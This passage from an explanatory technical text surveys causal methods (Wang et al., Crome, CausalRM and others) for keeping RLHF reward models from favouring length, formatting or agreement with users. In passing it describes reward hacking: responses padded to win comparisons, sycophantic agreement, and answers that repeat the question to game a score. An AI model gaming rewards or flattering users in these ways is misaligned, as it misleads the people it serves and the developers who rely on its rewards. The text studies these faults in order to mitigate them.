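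In the last row, where raters like length itself, a reward model that favors long responses predicts their preferences correctly, and making responses longer will win more comparisons. Length is a shortcut only because developers want quality, which the raters' choices don't quite measure. New comparisons from the same raters would help in the first two rows, because padded responses would stop winning. In the last row, they would only confirm the preference for length, and retraining on them could produce a stable reward model that still favors padding.

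Formatting could fit any of these rows. A numbered list may help a reader follow instructions, or it may just look impressive. Agreement depends on both the correct answer and the user's belief, since a correct response will agree with a user who is right. If users are right 80% of the time, always agreeing with them is 80% accurate. On harder questions, where users are right only 30% of the time, it is only 30% accurate. Raters may also enjoy being agreed with, and if so, they will reward agreement even when it is wrong.

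Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the length or formatting of a response while keeping its content the same, then asking raters to compare the versions and experts to judge their quality. Several are probably true at once, and the mix may differ between mathematics and casual conversation.

### Causal methods for reward models

Causal methods for reward modelling make different assumptions about these questions. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw a graph in which a spurious factor Z, such as length, affects the response and also has a direct arrow to the raters' label, as it would if raters liked length itself. They aim to make the reward counterfactually invariant to Z and, like Veitch and colleagues, penalize statistical dependence between Z and the model's output.

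They sort responses into bins by length and penalize the sum of the MMD distances (described earlier) between the reward distributions of every pair of bins. The basic version requires rewards to be independent of length overall. Another version applies the penalty separately to the responses that raters chose and the ones they rejected, which is close to requiring independence conditional on the target.

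One of their experiments shows why the choice matters. They used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but sounds unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response in 80% of the pairs and to the start of the rejected one in the other 20%. A reward model that detects only this phrase would therefore pick the chosen response 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues placed the phrase based on which response was chosen, so the graph for this dataset is label → phrase → response. The phrase is a mediator, like the background in Waterbirds, although their general graph has an arrow in the other direction. As with chest drains, the overall penalty would push even a perfect reward model away from the right answers, while the version that separates chosen and rejected responses would not.

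Wang and colleagues report that their approach reduces bias from length, agreement, irrelevant concepts and demographic groups. Developers who use it should still first ask how a feature such as length came to correlate with the label. If better answers need more words, making rewards independent of length will penalize some of them for the words they need.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid having to list the spurious features. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and on certain causal attributes of the answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Length and formatting may correlate with these attributes for unknown and unstable reasons, but they have no effect of their own on the true reward. The method, called Crome, adds two kinds of training examples:

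1. A language model identifies the causal attributes for a question and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
2. The method takes a pair of answers and attaches an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the reward model learns to score them as a tie.

The ties matter because a rewrite can change more than one thing. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the rewritten pairs could teach the reward model to favor length. When the answers are paired with an unrelated question, they are labeled a tie, so the longer one no longer wins. Srivastava and colleagues then keep mainly the new examples that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

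On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of 13.18% on safety and 7.19% on reasoning. It also did better than other methods at choosing the best of several responses to the same question, including when there were many. This is encouraging because a larger set is more likely to include a bad response with some unusual feature that the reward model scores too highly. But choosing among responses is a less demanding test than training a language model to maximize the reward.

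The ties may not remove every preference for length. Suppose a reward model multiplies relevance by the sum of accuracy and length. It will score two irrelevant answers as a tie, since their relevance is zero, but still prefer the longer of two equally accurate relevant answers. To rule this out, the training data would need pairs of relevant answers with the same content but different lengths. The method's graph also leaves out raters who like length itself, even though their original choices remain in the training data.

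*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes CausalRM, which tries to separate the causes of quality by dividing the reward model's internal representation into a causal part and a non-causal part. The researchers grouped the chosen responses to mathematical problems by length and found that the average reward was nearly the same in each group, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 between the averages. Looking only at chosen responses is sensible because it avoids penalizing a model if correct answers tend to be longer. But similar averages don't prove that length has no effect on the reward. If longer chosen answers were slightly worse, for example, a preference for length could cancel out the difference in quality.

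*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead uses a causal graph in which the user's intention behind the prompt affects the reward, and its method tries to strengthen that link. It measures how well a response fulfils the intention by predicting the prompt from the response, and adds the resulting score to the reward model's training objective. Generic praise would fit thousands of prompts, so it should score badly. But a response that merely repeats the question might score well, so developers would need to check that language models don't learn to do this.
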